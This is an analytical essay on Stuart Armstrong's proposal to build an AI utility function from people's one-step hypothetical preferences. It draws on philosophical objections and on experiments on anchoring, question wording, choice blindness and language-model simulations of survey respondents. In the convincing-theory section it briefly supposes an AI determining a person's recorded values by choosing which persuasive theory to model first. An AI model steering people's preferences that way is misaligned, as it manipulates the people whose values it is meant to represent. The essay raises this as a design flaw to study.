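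Dai's example was total hedonistic utilitarianism, the theory that the best world is the one with the most pleasure after subtracting the pain. If this theory is true but most people don't accept it, a synthesis of their preferences might devote only a small part of the universe's resources to producing pleasure. By the theory's standard, this would be a terrible outcome, even if everyone was satisfied with it.

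Armstrong replied that he would defer to anyone who had a specific moral theory and compelling reasons to follow it, but he thought this very unlikely. The more he had worked on the subject, the less coherent he had found moral realism, and he wanted realists to define their terms and start proving their claims. He was also willing to add some realist assumptions to the synthesis, because he expected them to change the result only slightly, from one adequate outcome to another.

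Much of the disagreement is about whether an adequate outcome is enough. Armstrong thought people care more about losing something precious than about missing an enormous gain. For example, they would hate a totalitarian takeover even if it made them much richer. Dai did not feel this way, and Armstrong replied, "You may not be the most typical of persons". But if Dai is right about what is at stake, a scheme that suits typical people could still lose most of what matters.

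Dai also worried that competition between AI developers might force people to fix their values permanently before they understood how to do philosophy well. Dai had a small hope that somebody would find an account of good philosophical method that most philosophically sophisticated people would recognise as right, as happened with the methods of mathematics and science. If nobody did, countries and companies would need to coordinate to stop competition from forcing the decision.

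Armstrong's scheme relies on each person's own meta-preferences, and Dai thought many people's meta-preferences were terrible. He would have worried less about applying the scheme to a moral philosopher like William MacAskill. Armstrong said that in bad cases he would give more weight to ordinary preferences than to meta-preferences. Dai also objected that people with different meta-preferences would end up with different values, and that they couldn't all be right. Armstrong replied that some versions of moral realism allow different moral facts for humans and AIs. He thought it was not much of a stretch to suppose the facts might also differ from person to person.

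Dai then asked whether the AI would have to learn to do philosophy if MacAskill wanted to discover his values that way. Armstrong said that the AI could simulate MacAskill until the simulated MacAskill thought he had found a good method. But Armstrong expected his own system to produce something rougher, which MacAskill would accept while finding parts of it ad hoc. Dai raised a similar problem about the June agenda. Someone may value pleasant conscious experiences without knowing which physical systems have them, and finding out seems to require philosophy. Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning could not yet do this, and treated it as part of the problem of linking the symbols in people's heads to the world.

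These replies answer fairly well the objection that the scheme rules out moral realism, because the scheme can count people's wish to follow the moral truth, if there is one. They do less to address lock-in, where people who discover better philosophy may have no way to use it because the AI has already adopted a fixed utility function. Yudkowsky's proposal at least tries to give them a way, since the AI would ask what system people wanted and could replace itself or shut down.

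Armstrong did look for ways to allow moral growth in the June agenda. People could still learn facts, and a fair combination of many people's preferences could produce something like progress without changing any individual's values. He also considered programming values to become less selfish over time, but thought this felt like a cheat because everyone would already know where their values were going. Dai's position has a similar difficulty because, as another commenter observed, people must at some point hand over to a method they chose in advance, and they must judge that method with the philosophy they have.

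### Objections to the ideal adviser

Extended idealisation also has problems. Connie Rosati's 1995 article, the subject of Norlin's review, argues that a fully informed self may lack authority over the actual person. Suppose a tactless man constantly points out his friends' faults. To understand how this feels to them, his informed self would need empathy that the actual man lacks. The informed self might then want him to stop, but he might not care. Norlin compares him to someone who hates chocolate and has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of them would want it. Norlin adds that whether real people would care about such advice is an empirical question.

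A one-step answer mostly avoids this objection, because the tactless man gives the answer himself. But he may have ideals that conflict with his present motives, such as a wish to be kinder. Beaulieu's *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* discusses Rosati's complaint that full-information accounts identify people with their current motives and so handle such ideals badly. The complaint also applies to Armstrong's picture of a person at one moment. Beaulieu responds by counting personal ideals among a person's motives, and Armstrong does something similar by including meta-preferences.

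Rosati also doubts that a fully informed self is possible. Choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream doesn't change your tastes. But if the tactless man has to choose between a life of sympathy for others and a life of determined insensitivity, his adviser would have to be able to become two very different people to appreciate both lives fully, and might have no settled personality with which to prefer one. Norlin thinks this shows that such an adviser is hard to imagine, but not that one is impossible.

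David Sobel had raised a related difficulty in 1994. Part of the experience of growing up Amish may be not knowing what other lives are available. An adviser who remembered every other life could not have that experience. If the adviser instead lived each life in turn and forgot it before the next, they would eventually have to recover all the memories at once, and nothing guarantees that those memories would form a single point of view.

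The one-step method needs no such adviser, but it has the opposite problem because it requires people to judge lives they don't understand. Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply only to accounts on which a person knows everything about their options. Rosati might accept an account based on what people would want in "ordinary optimal conditions", when they are free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. Armstrong gets close to these conditions by considering a person over a week instead of at one hurried moment.

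David Enoch (2005) asked why we should idealise at all. If you want to know the time, it makes sense to trust someone with a good watch because they are more likely to be right. People who think that some things are good independently of our desires can defend idealisation in the same way. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer 2011) describes James Griffin's view that we can reasonably desire only what is good. On that view, information might help by showing us what is good. But if our reactions make things good, there is no independent answer for informed reactions to get right.

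Sobel tried to give a reason for idealizing that did not depend on independent values, and Enoch replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. He observed that philosophers who base moral facts on our responses usually privilege some of our actual responses instead of counting them all. Fred's boxes suggest a partial answer, because once Fred knows where the diamond is, his choice reflects what he wanted all along. This justifies correcting his factual beliefs, but making him more patient or empathetic is harder to justify this way.

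Enoch's question applies to a single step as well. Armstrong also privileges some responses, because he excludes answers given in abnormal situations and gives less weight to judgements about extreme cases. He has a practical reason for allowing at least one step, since people have no ready answers about Neanderthals or signing chimpanzees. Otherwise he relies on a choice about what to count as a preference, as he acknowledges. That is consistent, but it gives someone who would rather allow ten steps little reason to change their mind.

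In 2021, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that there may be many equally good ways to idealise a person, leading to different values. He imagined a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate machines that compute something no human could understand. Carlsmith would rather have a world of happy puppies. This imagined self tells him that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake, and he doesn't know whether to believe it.

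In another of his examples, a novel contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to them. Before reading it, they might call this brainwashing, but afterwards they would say that the novel had opened their eyes. We can't decide which procedures to allow by asking which ones a person would approve of afterwards, because a procedure that changes someone's values can easily make them approve of it.

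Carlsmith also found no natural place to stop reflecting. If ten copies of him thinking for a thousand years would give a good answer, a hundred copies thinking for a billion years might give a better one, and further copies could check their work. He compared this to a game of naming the largest number.

Short questions face the same problem on a smaller scale. Two wordings of a question may get different answers, with nothing to show which wording is better, and stopping after one step is arbitrary. But the answers have had less chance to diverge, and the person can understand all of them. Carlsmith's reactions give this some support. He sometimes imagines advice from a ghost of himself that can travel anywhere and see everything but is not much cleverer than he is, and he trusts it more because it is so ordinary. He doesn't conclude that people should stop early, though. He thinks imagined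 selves can advise a person, who must still choose which to follow.

A reader of Carlsmith's essay added that the value of reflection depends on how settled a person's values already are. People who are very unsure have little to lose from an open-ended process, while people with firm convictions could lose something they care about. This suggests that the right amount of reflection could differ between people, and between topics for the same person. For example, Maya might want to think for years about chimpanzees but not at all about whether she loves her children.

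### The rich person who might become poor

Armstrong's example about saving shows how much can depend on the stopping point. Victor is rich, and an AI wants to know whether a poor Victor should save money or spend it. It has three judgements to work with:

- A prediction: if Victor were poor, he would put spending before saving.
- Victor's present view: "If I were poor, I would put saving first."
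- Victor's plan: "If I were poor, I would ask my personal accountant for the best plan for poor people."

Armstrong discards the plan as factually wrong because a poor Victor would not have a personal accountant. Victor may still genuinely want good advice, and the AI could record that preference separately.

The prediction is many steps away from the real Victor, though it might look like the best guide because it describes the person who would have to live on the money. Victor doesn't have this preference and may never have it, and an AI could influence it by influencing how he lost his money.

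Victor's present view is his one-step answer, and it accurately describes what he wants now for a poorer version of himself. But he would change his mind. If the AI followed his present view and locked what remained in a savings account when he lost his fortune, Victor would be unable to pay for heating. He would be furious with his former self, who made the rule without ever having been cold. Rosati's point about appreciating other lives applies because the rich Victor is judging a life he has never lived.

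Pettigrew (2018) describes a similar choice in *Choosing for Changing Selves*. Fernando can sign a binding agreement to give 10% of his pension to effective charities. He wants to do it, but he knows that once he retires he will prefer to leave the money to his children. Pettigrew asks whether people in this position should go by their present, future or past values, or some mixture. Armstrong describes a person at one moment, which favours present values. This is convenient for a definition, but it doesn't show that Fernando should ignore his future values.

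Armstrong did not choose between the prediction and Victor's present view. He expected the synthesis to reach an acceptable result whichever had priority, but nobody has built such a system to test this. He also suggested that an AI could avoid situations where a person's preferences are ambiguous. For instance, if a technology could copy people into computers but lost something in the process, avoiding it might be wiser than working out what the copies would want. That advice is less useful for poverty, because many people cannot avoid it.

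### The convincing-theory loophole

Suppose a questioner asks Maya how she wants to form her opinions, and she replies, "If a long theory convinces me, I want to believe it." The question is short, and her answer is sensible and sincere. The questioner records her answer as a meta-preference with a high weight.

The AI now predicts which long theories would convince her. It finds one, perhaps a 900-page treatise on animal rights, and works out what she would want after reading it. It then includes those preferences in the synthesis, because she said she wanted to believe whatever convinced her. The limits on prompts never apply, because nobody asks her a long question or shows her any of the treatise. But the AI is acting on the views she would have after a great deal of persuasion, which the one-step method was supposed to exclude.

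Armstrong saw that this meta-preference would in practice remove the restrictions. His rule against conditions that take a lot of information to meet would exclude it, but that would override something Maya really wants.

He also suggested that the meta-preference might cancel itself out, because many different theories can sound convincing. If one treatise would persuade Maya to close the zoo and another would persuade her to keep it open, her wish to believe convincing theories supports both equally and gives the AI no direction. This works only if the theories are evenly matched, which they wouldn't be if twenty convincing treatises favoured closing the zoo and only three favoured keeping it open. A reader who has accepted one theory may also no longer find its rival convincing, so an AI could determine the result by choosing which theory to consider first.

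Blocking the loophole also disadvantages people like the philosopher in Dai's example, who wants above all to work out his values through long argument. If Armstrong's rule excludes that wish, the synthesis leaves out what may be the philosopher's most important meta-preference. Armstrong could make an exception for him, but would then need a reason to refuse Maya, who asked for much the same thing more briefly. How much such a wish should change the result depends on how much weight the AI gives meta-preferences when it combines a person's answers.

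## Asking the question without creating the answer

Alexey Turchin, a reader who writes about existential risk and comments online as avturchin, asked Armstrong whether hypotheticals reveal preferences or force people to choose. Armstrong answered, "a bit of both".

Turchin worried that a person's first answer might be arbitrary and that the person might then stick to it. Armstrong replied that nobody would ask most of the questions. This addresses only the second worry, and only within his definition, where each question comes first, so the person has no earlier answer to defend. But if the first answer was arbitrary, the counterfactual map still records it as a preference like any other.

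Some first answers aren't arbitrary. In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, Armstrong mentions Wei Dai's point that translators know a lot they can't recall until someone gives them words to translate. Similarly, Maya has never thought about the chimpanzee that signs to leave the zoo, but her settled views on animals and promises may lead her to the same answer whenever anyone asks.

We can describe the difference with a number. Let p be the proportion of
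possible occasions for first asking Maya on which she would say the zoo should let the chimpanzee go. If p is 0.95, the question reveals a view she more or less already had. If p is 0.5, her answer depends on the wording or her mood, and the question has forced her to choose.

A single survey can't separate these cases. If half of a thousand people say yes, they may be 500 firm supporters and 500 firm opponents, or a thousand people who could have gone either way. Asking everyone twice would help if people forgot their first answers, because

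chance of two different answers = 2p(1 − p).

If someone answers a yes-or-no question twice, independently, with probability p of saying yes each time, the two answers will differ about 10% of the time when p is 0.95 and 50% of the time when p is 0.5. But people remember their earlier answers. If four in five undecided people repeat their first answer, only 10% of the undecided will change theirs, and they will look almost exactly as settled as people who had a firm view from the start.

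Armstrong's reply fails here because an AI would have to estimate the map from real answers, and people remember what they said and build on it. This tendency to stick to earlier answers, which Armstrong set aside, can hide the arbitrariness that worried Turchin.

### Questions that change later choices

A hypothetical question can affect what people do next even if they know it is hypothetical. In several experiments, Fitzsimons and Shiv (2001), in *Nonconscious and Contaminative Effects of Hypothetical Questions on Subsequent Decision Making*, found that such questions substantially changed behaviour and that people could not prevent this. Thinking harder about the question made the effect larger, mainly when the hypothetical information was relevant to the later decision.

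Stanford GSB's *Hypothetically Speaking, Beware* (2011) describes an experiment in which people chose between political candidates. Fewer people voted for a candidate after a question like those in push polls, which spread a rumour by asking how voters would react if it were true. In a later experiment, the researchers asked real prospective jurors how learning that the defendant belonged to a gang would affect their impartiality. The questionnaire included an instruction not to draw conclusions about the case from its questions, but these jurors still gave more guilty verdicts and harsher sentences, on paper, than jurors who had not seen the question.

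Baba Shiv's explanation is that the question brings a stereotype to mind, and people then respond to its content and forget the "if". Psychologists call this accessibility. Armstrong's method also depends on questions that bring views to mind, so a question can reveal one view and bias the next. "A bit of both" is therefore a more accurate answer than it might seem.

*Wolves in sheep's clothing* (Moore, Neal and colleagues, 2012) found that a delay between the question and the decision and awareness of the influence each weakened the effect. Medical News Today describes an experiment in which jurors seemed to correct for the question, since they were less likely to find the defendant guilty and recommended shorter sentences. According to *When Consumers Do Not Recognize “Benign” Intention Questions as Persuasion Attempts* (Williams, Fitzsimons and Block, 2004), people make such corrections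 when they see a question as an attempt to persuade them and have attention to spare, but they usually don't see a plain question about their intentions that way. A questioner could warn them, but people can overcorrect, so a warning doesn't reliably restore their original view.

Hypothetical questions can also create false memories. Gillian Murphy, Laura Lynch, Elizabeth Loftus and Rebecca Egan ran four studies with 1,290 participants. People who had answered push-poll questions were more likely to report remembering a matching news story that the researchers had invented, according to the abstract reproduced on Election Law Blog.

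Many of these experiments used insinuations about someone the participants were about to judge. A question about Neanderthals contains no such insinuation, so its effects may well be weaker. But Maya might still feel differently about her next visit to the zoo after imagining a chimpanzee that asks to leave.

Survey researchers have a separate complaint about hypothetical questions. Kaderabek and Sinibaldi warn in *Assessing Measurement Error in Hypothetical Questions* that the answers may not reflect the truth, and that researchers who use them must often assume that attitudes match behaviour. This matters less to Armstrong, who wants to know how a person judges a situation, not how they would act in it.

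### Arbitrary numbers and orderly prices

The best-known evidence that a first question can create a preference comes from *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003). Fifty-five business students were shown six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. For each product, they wrote down whether they would buy it for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then the most they would pay. A random draw could turn either answer into a real purchase, so the students had a reason to answer honestly.

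The digits should have made no difference, but students with numbers above the median offered 57% to 107% more than the others, depending on the product. Psychologists call this effect anchoring. For the keyboard, the 20% of students with the highest numbers offered $56 on average, and the 20% with the lowest offered $16.

The students' rankings were much steadier. More than 95% valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and more than 95% valued a highly rated wine above a lower-rated one. They seemed to know which product they preferred without knowing what either was worth to them.

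Ariely and his colleagues then tested something with no market price, an unpleasant high-pitched noise. They played it to 132 people, then asked some whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, asked others the same about 50 cents, and asked the rest neither question. Participants then named the lowest payment they would accept to hear noises of different lengths. Those who had considered 50 cents wanted about 60 cents on average, and those who had considered 10 cents wanted about 40. The gap remained through nine rounds, so hearing the noise repeatedly did not correct it.

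Everyone wanted more money for longer noises, and the ratios between the prices for different lengths were about the same in every group. Someone who saw only one group's answers would have concluded that its members knew exactly how much they disliked the noise.

This is both reassuring and worrying for Armstrong. He needs only the relative weights of a person's preferences, and the anchor did not distort the relative prices of a short and a long noise. But the weights also have to be comparable across different topics. If a person prices noise in one interview after hearing 50 cents mentioned, and wine in another with no figure mentioned, the weight of noise relative to wine will be about 50% higher than if the first interview had mentioned 10 cents. In another of the experiments, participants ranked the noise against annoyances such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk, and the anchor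 did not affect the ranking. This suggests asking people to compare things directly wherever possible, instead of asking for a separate number for each.

Another experiment is relevant to Armstrong's rule that only the first intervention counts. Forty-four students priced three different but similarly unpleasant noises. Before each noise, the researchers asked about a payment, which rose from 10 to 50 to 90 cents for some students and fell from 90 to 50 to 10 for the rest. By the third noise, both groups had considered the same three amounts. The group that started at 90 cents wanted 63 cents, even though it had just considered 10, while the group that started at 10 wanted 45. The first amount had a more lasting effect than the later ones, which is roughly what Turchin feared.

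Discussion with other people may not help either. When Ariely and colleagues made participants bid against each other in groups of six to eight, the bids within each group moved closer together, but towards the level set by that group's anchor.

Other researchers have had mixed success in repeating these results. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis tested 78 students in 2012 and found no effect on the prices offered for any of six products. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, ran three new experiments with 392 students and found a smaller effect each time. In the first, students with the highest numbers offered 1.3 to 1.8 times as much as those with the lowest for products like the original ones, compared with 2.2 to 3.5 times in 2003. When they combined their data with the earlier studies, the correlation between the anchor and the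 price was 0.27, so the anchor accounted for about 7% of the variation in prices. Asking some students to recall what they had previously paid for similar products did not prevent the effect.

In *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, Maniadis, Tufano and List repeated the noise experiment and reported that it did not replicate. Their groups differed by 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.94 in the original. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2013) replied in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review* that the new data were too imprecise to settle anything, because they were compatible with both no effect and one as large as 0.64 standard deviations. Nearly half of the prices were 10 cents or less, which left little room for a low anchor to reduce them.

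The largest review, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, covers 2,601 effect sizes. It found an average difference between high and low anchors of about 0.8 standard deviations, which remains large after allowing for unpublished null results. It also suggests that the effect shrinks or disappears when the anchor is random or people have money at stake, as they did in the 2003 experiments. Maniadis describes a review of 53 studies of prices alone, which found a moderate effect, smaller than in the early reports. Random anchors had smaller effects in that review too, but financial incentives made no clear difference.

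The findings about social security numbers are the most memorable in this research but among the least secure. There is stronger evidence that suggesting a plausible figure affects answers, as in "Would you give £50 a year to protect chimpanzees?" A questioner is also much more likely to do this by accident than to mention a social security number.

### Defending an opinion one never gave

Turchin vaguely remembered research in which people gave an answer and later rationalised it. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) gave people answers they had never chosen. They asked 160 volunteers in a Swedish park to rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Some volunteers rated general principles and others rated current controversies, such as government surveillance of email.

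The questionnaire used a magic trick to reverse some of the volunteers' answers. When a volunteer turned the page, a slip of paper carrying some of the statements came off, exposing statements with the opposite meaning beside the same ratings. Someone who had strongly agreed that the government should not read people's email now appeared to have strongly agreed that it should. The researchers asked volunteers to read out and explain three answers, two of them reversed.

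The volunteers caught just under half of the reversals, including those where they said only afterwards that something had seemed wrong. Overall, 69% accepted at least one reversed answer, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of a view they had given minutes before. The undetected reversals were large, moving an opinion by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale. Three judges who didn't know the ratings read transcripts and estimated each speaker's position. Their estimates correlated with the displayed rating at 0.71 for accepted reversals and 0.59 for untouched answers, so the volunteers defended the reversed opinions at least as clearly as their own.

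An honest questioner doesn't swap people's answers, so we can't infer much from the experiment about how often a one-step question would create a false answer. But it shows that a good explanation is weak evidence that someone held the view beforehand. Even if Maya gives three thoughtful reasons for freeing the chimpanzee, she might have given equally thoughtful reasons for keeping it.

The volunteers also could not reliably say which of their opinions were firm. Those who said they generally held strong moral convictions noticed no more reversals than anyone else. Volunteers noticed more reversals when their original ratings were more extreme, but they still missed 31% of reversals at the ends of the scale. Politically active volunteers did better on current controversies, which suggests that involvement with an issue helps.

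Hall and colleagues thought it would go too far to discard every opinion that fails such a test, because they would have had to conclude that half the Swedish population had no articulated views on the most visible moral issues of the day. They also suggested that some of this flexibility might be a healthy openness to change. Similarly, if Armstrong accepted only answers that nothing could shift, he might have very little left to put into the utility function.

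Related experiments suggest that a planted choice can change people's preferences as well as their explanations. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) note that when people are given an option they rejected as if they had chosen it, they have shown an increased liking for it within seconds. They add that researchers have replicated the failure to notice such swaps in several domains. Hall and his colleagues told their volunteers about the trick before anyone could measure how long the new liking would last.

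### Whether answers last, and whether thinking helps

If first answers were mostly accidents, people who had forgotten them should often give different ones later. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler and colleagues (2024) tested this by asking people which of two patients should receive a kidney. Participants answered in ten separate sessions, and some pairs of patients came up repeatedly. The researchers compared uncontroversial pairs, on which more than 90% of participants agreed, with controversial pairs, on which fewer than 75% agreed.

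On controversial pairs, people changed their answers roughly 10 to 18% of the time, and more often when they found the decision hard and took longer over it. Their answers were far from random, as Armstrong predicted, but changed often enough to matter to the patients. Models trained on a participant's answers from different sessions made significantly different predictions, so an AI that interviewed someone on Tuesday might allocate some kidneys differently from one that interviewed them on Friday.

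The other 82 to 90% of answers are harder to interpret, because repeating identical questions can't distinguish people who had a settled view from those who may have remembered the pair. Some evidence suggests that the answers reflect real differences between people. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) reports that, for preferences collected over two weeks, models fitted to each individual predicted choices better than models fitted to groups.

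*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) separates response instability, in which someone answers the same kidney question differently, from model instability, in which the rule that best describes their choices changes. Suppose a man who usually favours younger patients picks an older patient one evening when he is tired, then goes back to his usual choices. His rule has not changed, so an AI should probably ignore the lapse. If he starts to favour patients with dependent children in every session, he may have changed his mind, and the AI would be wrong to average his old choices with his new ones.

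More thought may not improve people's answers, at least when it begins after the question, although the commenter on Armstrong's violin example expected it to. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman reported in 2015 that professional philosophers' judgements about trolley problems were affected by the order of presentation, and their judgements about another dilemma by its wording. Making the philosophers pause and consider different versions of the case did not reduce either effect. The effects were no smaller among philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion.

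This fits the findings that people who think harder about a hypothetical are more affected by it, and that the students who recalled past prices were no less anchored. Someone who starts from a suggested answer may spend the extra time finding support for it. So asking someone to think carefully for a minute is not a way to undo the effect of a badly worded question. These experiments don't refute the case for extended reflection, because none of them tested years of reading and argument.

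### A procedure for asking

To find out what people like Maya think about the signing chimpanzee, a questioner could reasonably start with a first version like, "Suppose a chimpanzee in a zoo learned enough sign language to ask to leave. Would it be better if the zoo let it go or kept it?" This gives both options and no reason for either. It also avoids suggesting a figure or inventing a fact about a real zoo that someone might later remember as news.

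People also need a way not to choose. Because Armstrong's judgement function distinguishes indifference from never having compared the options, the questioner should offer both "equally good" and "I have no view". Some people will choose "no view" to save effort, so it is worth requiring a random part of the sample to choose an option. If most people decline when they can, and those forced to choose split evenly and switch sides whenever the wording changes, the forced answers are probably guesses.

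The questioner then needs at least one other wording, such as "Would it be better if the zoo kept the animal or gave it up?", and should decide at random who gets which. Each person's first answer is the least influenced by other questions. If the interview continues, the questioner should randomise the order of the questions and record it, so that others can check whether one answer influenced the next. People should answer separately, because a group may just agree with whatever its first speaker happened to say.

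A survey might put each version to 200 people and find that 70% favour releasing the chimpanzee when asked whether the zoo should let it go, but only 40% do when asked whether the zoo should give it up. If the groups are otherwise alike, at least 30% of people would have answered differently had they heard the other version. With 200 people in each group, chance alone will rarely produce a gap of more than 10 percentage points, but with 20 in each it could easily produce one of almost 30.

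A month later, the questioner returns and swaps the versions. If the first group falls to 40% and the second rises to 70%, people are following whichever wording they have just heard. If the groups stay at 70% and 40%, the first wording gave some people an answer and they have kept it. If both groups end up near 55%, both effects are probably present. The swap is needed because if each group heard the same wording again, the numbers would stay steady under either explanation. A third group, which hears the question for the first time in the second month, would show whether public opinion has changed, perhaps because of a news story about zoos.

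The one-month gap before the retest is a compromise, because a longer gap gives people more time to forget what they said but also more time to change their minds. A month is already longer than the week or so that Armstrong's definition covers, so a different answer at the retest is not necessarily a mistake.

To find out whether the hypothetical has changed people's ordinary opinions, the questioner should wait a while, then ask both people who heard about the signing chimpanzee and people who didn't a familiar question, such as whether they approve of zoos. Asking "Did that question change your mind?" is simpler but much less reliable. Graham and Coppock (2021) found that such questions exaggerate how much attitudes have changed, partly because people use them to give their overall opinion. For example, Alabama voters who said that sexual misconduct allegations made them more likely to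 support the Senate candidate Roy Moore may have meant that they supported him anyway.

The record should include the question's exact wording, its place in the interview, the date and the time taken to answer. It should also say who asked, because Armstrong expects the reaction to a question to depend on who asks it. Every wording the questioner tried should be included too, since someone with a motive to distort the result could otherwise report only the most convenient one.

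The table shows how the main failures would appear in such a record. They can occur together, and almost none of them would be visible in a single interview.

| What has gone wrong | What the data look like |
|---|---|
| The wording determined the answer | Groups that heard different wordings first give different answers |
| One question influenced the next | Answers depend on which question came before, but first answers to the same wording agree |
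| The question created an answer that stuck | Groups differ at first and stay apart after the questioner swaps the wordings |
| People have no settled view | At a retest, many people switch in each direction while the totals barely move |
| People have changed their minds since | Most switches go the same way, and answers to related questions move with them |
| The amounts are arbitrary | Groups that saw different figures name different amounts but rank the options alike |
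| People guessed the purpose and overcorrected | Those who noticed a suggested answer lean away from it more than people who saw no suggestion |

### When the subject is new

The theory in *Coherent Arbitrariness* supports Armstrong's expectation that answers about new subjects will be less consistent. It holds that a person without relevant past choices is highly sensitive to irrelevant influences, and becomes consistent after making a first choice that later ones can follow. In some cases, people may not even know whether they like or dislike something. *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, describes three studies in which some people had no prior sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after trying a sample.

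Direct evidence about unfamiliar questions is limited, because most of these experiments used familiar material. The students had seen wine and keyboards before, the Swedish volunteers had read about surveillance, and the philosophers knew the trolley problem, yet their answers still changed. A questioner should expect at least as much trouble with questions about Neanderthals and signing chimpanzees. It is hard to say how much more, because nobody in these studies gave the same people matched sets of familiar and unfamiliar questions.

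The theory also gives a reason to put less weight on consistency on familiar subjects. Someone may have given the same opinion of zoos for thirty years because of how a teacher first put the question to them. With a new question, the questioner can at least see how much the wording matters before the person commits to an answer.

Some contradictions will be informative, as Armstrong hoped. Suppose people favour release when the chimpanzee "asks to leave" but favour keeping it when the chimpanzee "makes the sign for outside". They may be imagining an animal that understands its situation in the first case and one that has learned a trick in the second. The questioner can test this by adding the same sentence to both versions: "Assume that it understands what leaving would mean." If the answers then agree, the wordings had led people to assume different facts, and the contradiction has shown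 that they care whether the chimpanzee understands. If the answers still differ, the wording itself is probably affecting them, and averaging over phrasings would not show that anyone holds the resulting view.

All of this works better for groups than for Maya. In a group, different people can hear different wordings first, but Maya can hear about the signing chimpanzee for the first time only once. The questioner can learn from other people how much the wording usually matters, and can ask Maya again a month later using the other wording. If the wording rarely changes people's answers and Maya gives the same answer twice, the questioner has fairly good evidence of what she thinks. If it changes the answers of thirty people in a hundred, the questioner should be much less confident in her first answer, however sure she sounds.

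## Estimating the answers a person never gives

Suppose a questioner has ten wordings of the question about the signing chimpanzee and could ask Maya any of them in the morning, at midday or in the evening on any day of a given week. That makes 210 entries in Armstrong's counterfactual map, and at most one of them can be the question she actually hears first. The questioner has to predict her other 209 answers, along with her reactions to Neanderthals, conscious plants and all the other subjects there won't be time to ask about.

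### Pricing a small violin

Armstrong illustrated the problem with someone, here called Leo, deciding how much to pay for a small violin. In theory, a questioner could ask Leo for a price at many times and in many wordings. His prices would vary widely around a mean of about 5.5. Some of the variation would come from the time of day (morning, midday or evening) and from whether the questioner described the violin, accurately, as "handmade".

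These patterns give the questioner several alternatives to 5.5. The questioner could count each evening price more heavily to correct for there being fewer of them, which would raise the average a little. They could also decide that Leo is most himself at one time of day, or try to find out whether he really values handmade things or just briefly likes the word. Armstrong thought Leo's meta-preferences would be highly relevant to these choices.

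In practice, the questioner gets only one or two usable prices. An AI might be able to simulate the rest if it had a good model of Leo's brain, but Armstrong assumed it would not. It could still watch Leo price other things over a longer period and notice how mornings and certain words affect his prices. If Leo values objects in a broadly consistent way, without separate quirks for each one, the AI can apply what it has learned to a single price for the violin.

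Here is how that might work, with invented numbers. One morning, Leo offers 6 for a "handmade" violin. The AI has learned from his other purchases that he offers 1 less in the morning than he does on average, and 2 more when he hears that something is handmade. It corrects his answer for both:

6 + 1 − 2 = 5

A single answer is noisy, so the AI combines it with what it expected before asking. Suppose Leo's prices for similar objects led it to expect 5.5 for a violin without the special description. Its uncertainty about that figure has a variance of 4, while the noise in the corrected answer has a variance of 1. The standard way to combine the two is to weight each by 1 divided by its variance:

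estimate = (5 × 1 + 5.5 × ¼) ÷ (1 + ¼) = 5.1

The result is close to Leo's corrected answer because that answer has four times the weight of the AI's expectation.

Subtracting 2 for "handmade" assumes that the word biases Leo. If he cares how things are made, the extra 2 is part of what he wants, and the AI should add it back to get 7.1. More prices would not show which explanation is right, because Leo would offer the same amounts under either one. Adding 1 for the morning similarly assumes that Leo's average over the day represents him better than his mornings do.

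### Simulating a person with a language model

Researchers can use language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, to estimate many answers at once. They give the model a lot of information about someone and tell it to answer as that person would. They often call the result a digital twin.

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations of 1,052 American adults. Each participant spent about two hours telling an AI interviewer about their life and opinions, then completed surveys and experiments. Two weeks later, they answered the test questions again. The first version of the study reported that the simulations reproduced participants' answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own.

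A revision in November 2026 used a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. Given both the interview and the survey answers, it chose the same answer as the participant 72.8% of the time, while participants repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time. The ratio of the two is 92%, but such ratios can overstate how well a model does. Giving everyone the most common answer to each question was right 59.3% of the time, which is already 75% of the participants' own consistency. Knowing someone's age, sex, race and similar details raised accuracy only to 60.4%. With the interviews and surveys, the model closed about two thirds of the gap between the accuracy of the most common answer and participants' own consistency.

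Park and colleagues removed test questions that overlapped too closely with the material the model received, but the interviews still contained the answer to about one question in ten and gave a basis for inferring it for about four in ten. The same people also played five economic games for real money, in which they decided, for example, how much to share with a stranger. The interviews and surveys did not help the model predict these choices. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations missed people's choices by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.28 for predicting the group's average choice. People's own choices differed by 0.21 on average when they were retested.

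In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) made a similar test possible with public data. They asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions about their personality, abilities, finances and choices, and repeated 88 of the questions in a final session. Digital twins that had not seen the answers to those 88 questions predicted them with 71.7% accuracy. People's repeated answers matched their own earlier ones with 81.7% accuracy, and random guessing scored 59.2%. Random guessing scores this high because the measure gives partial credit. If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 83%.

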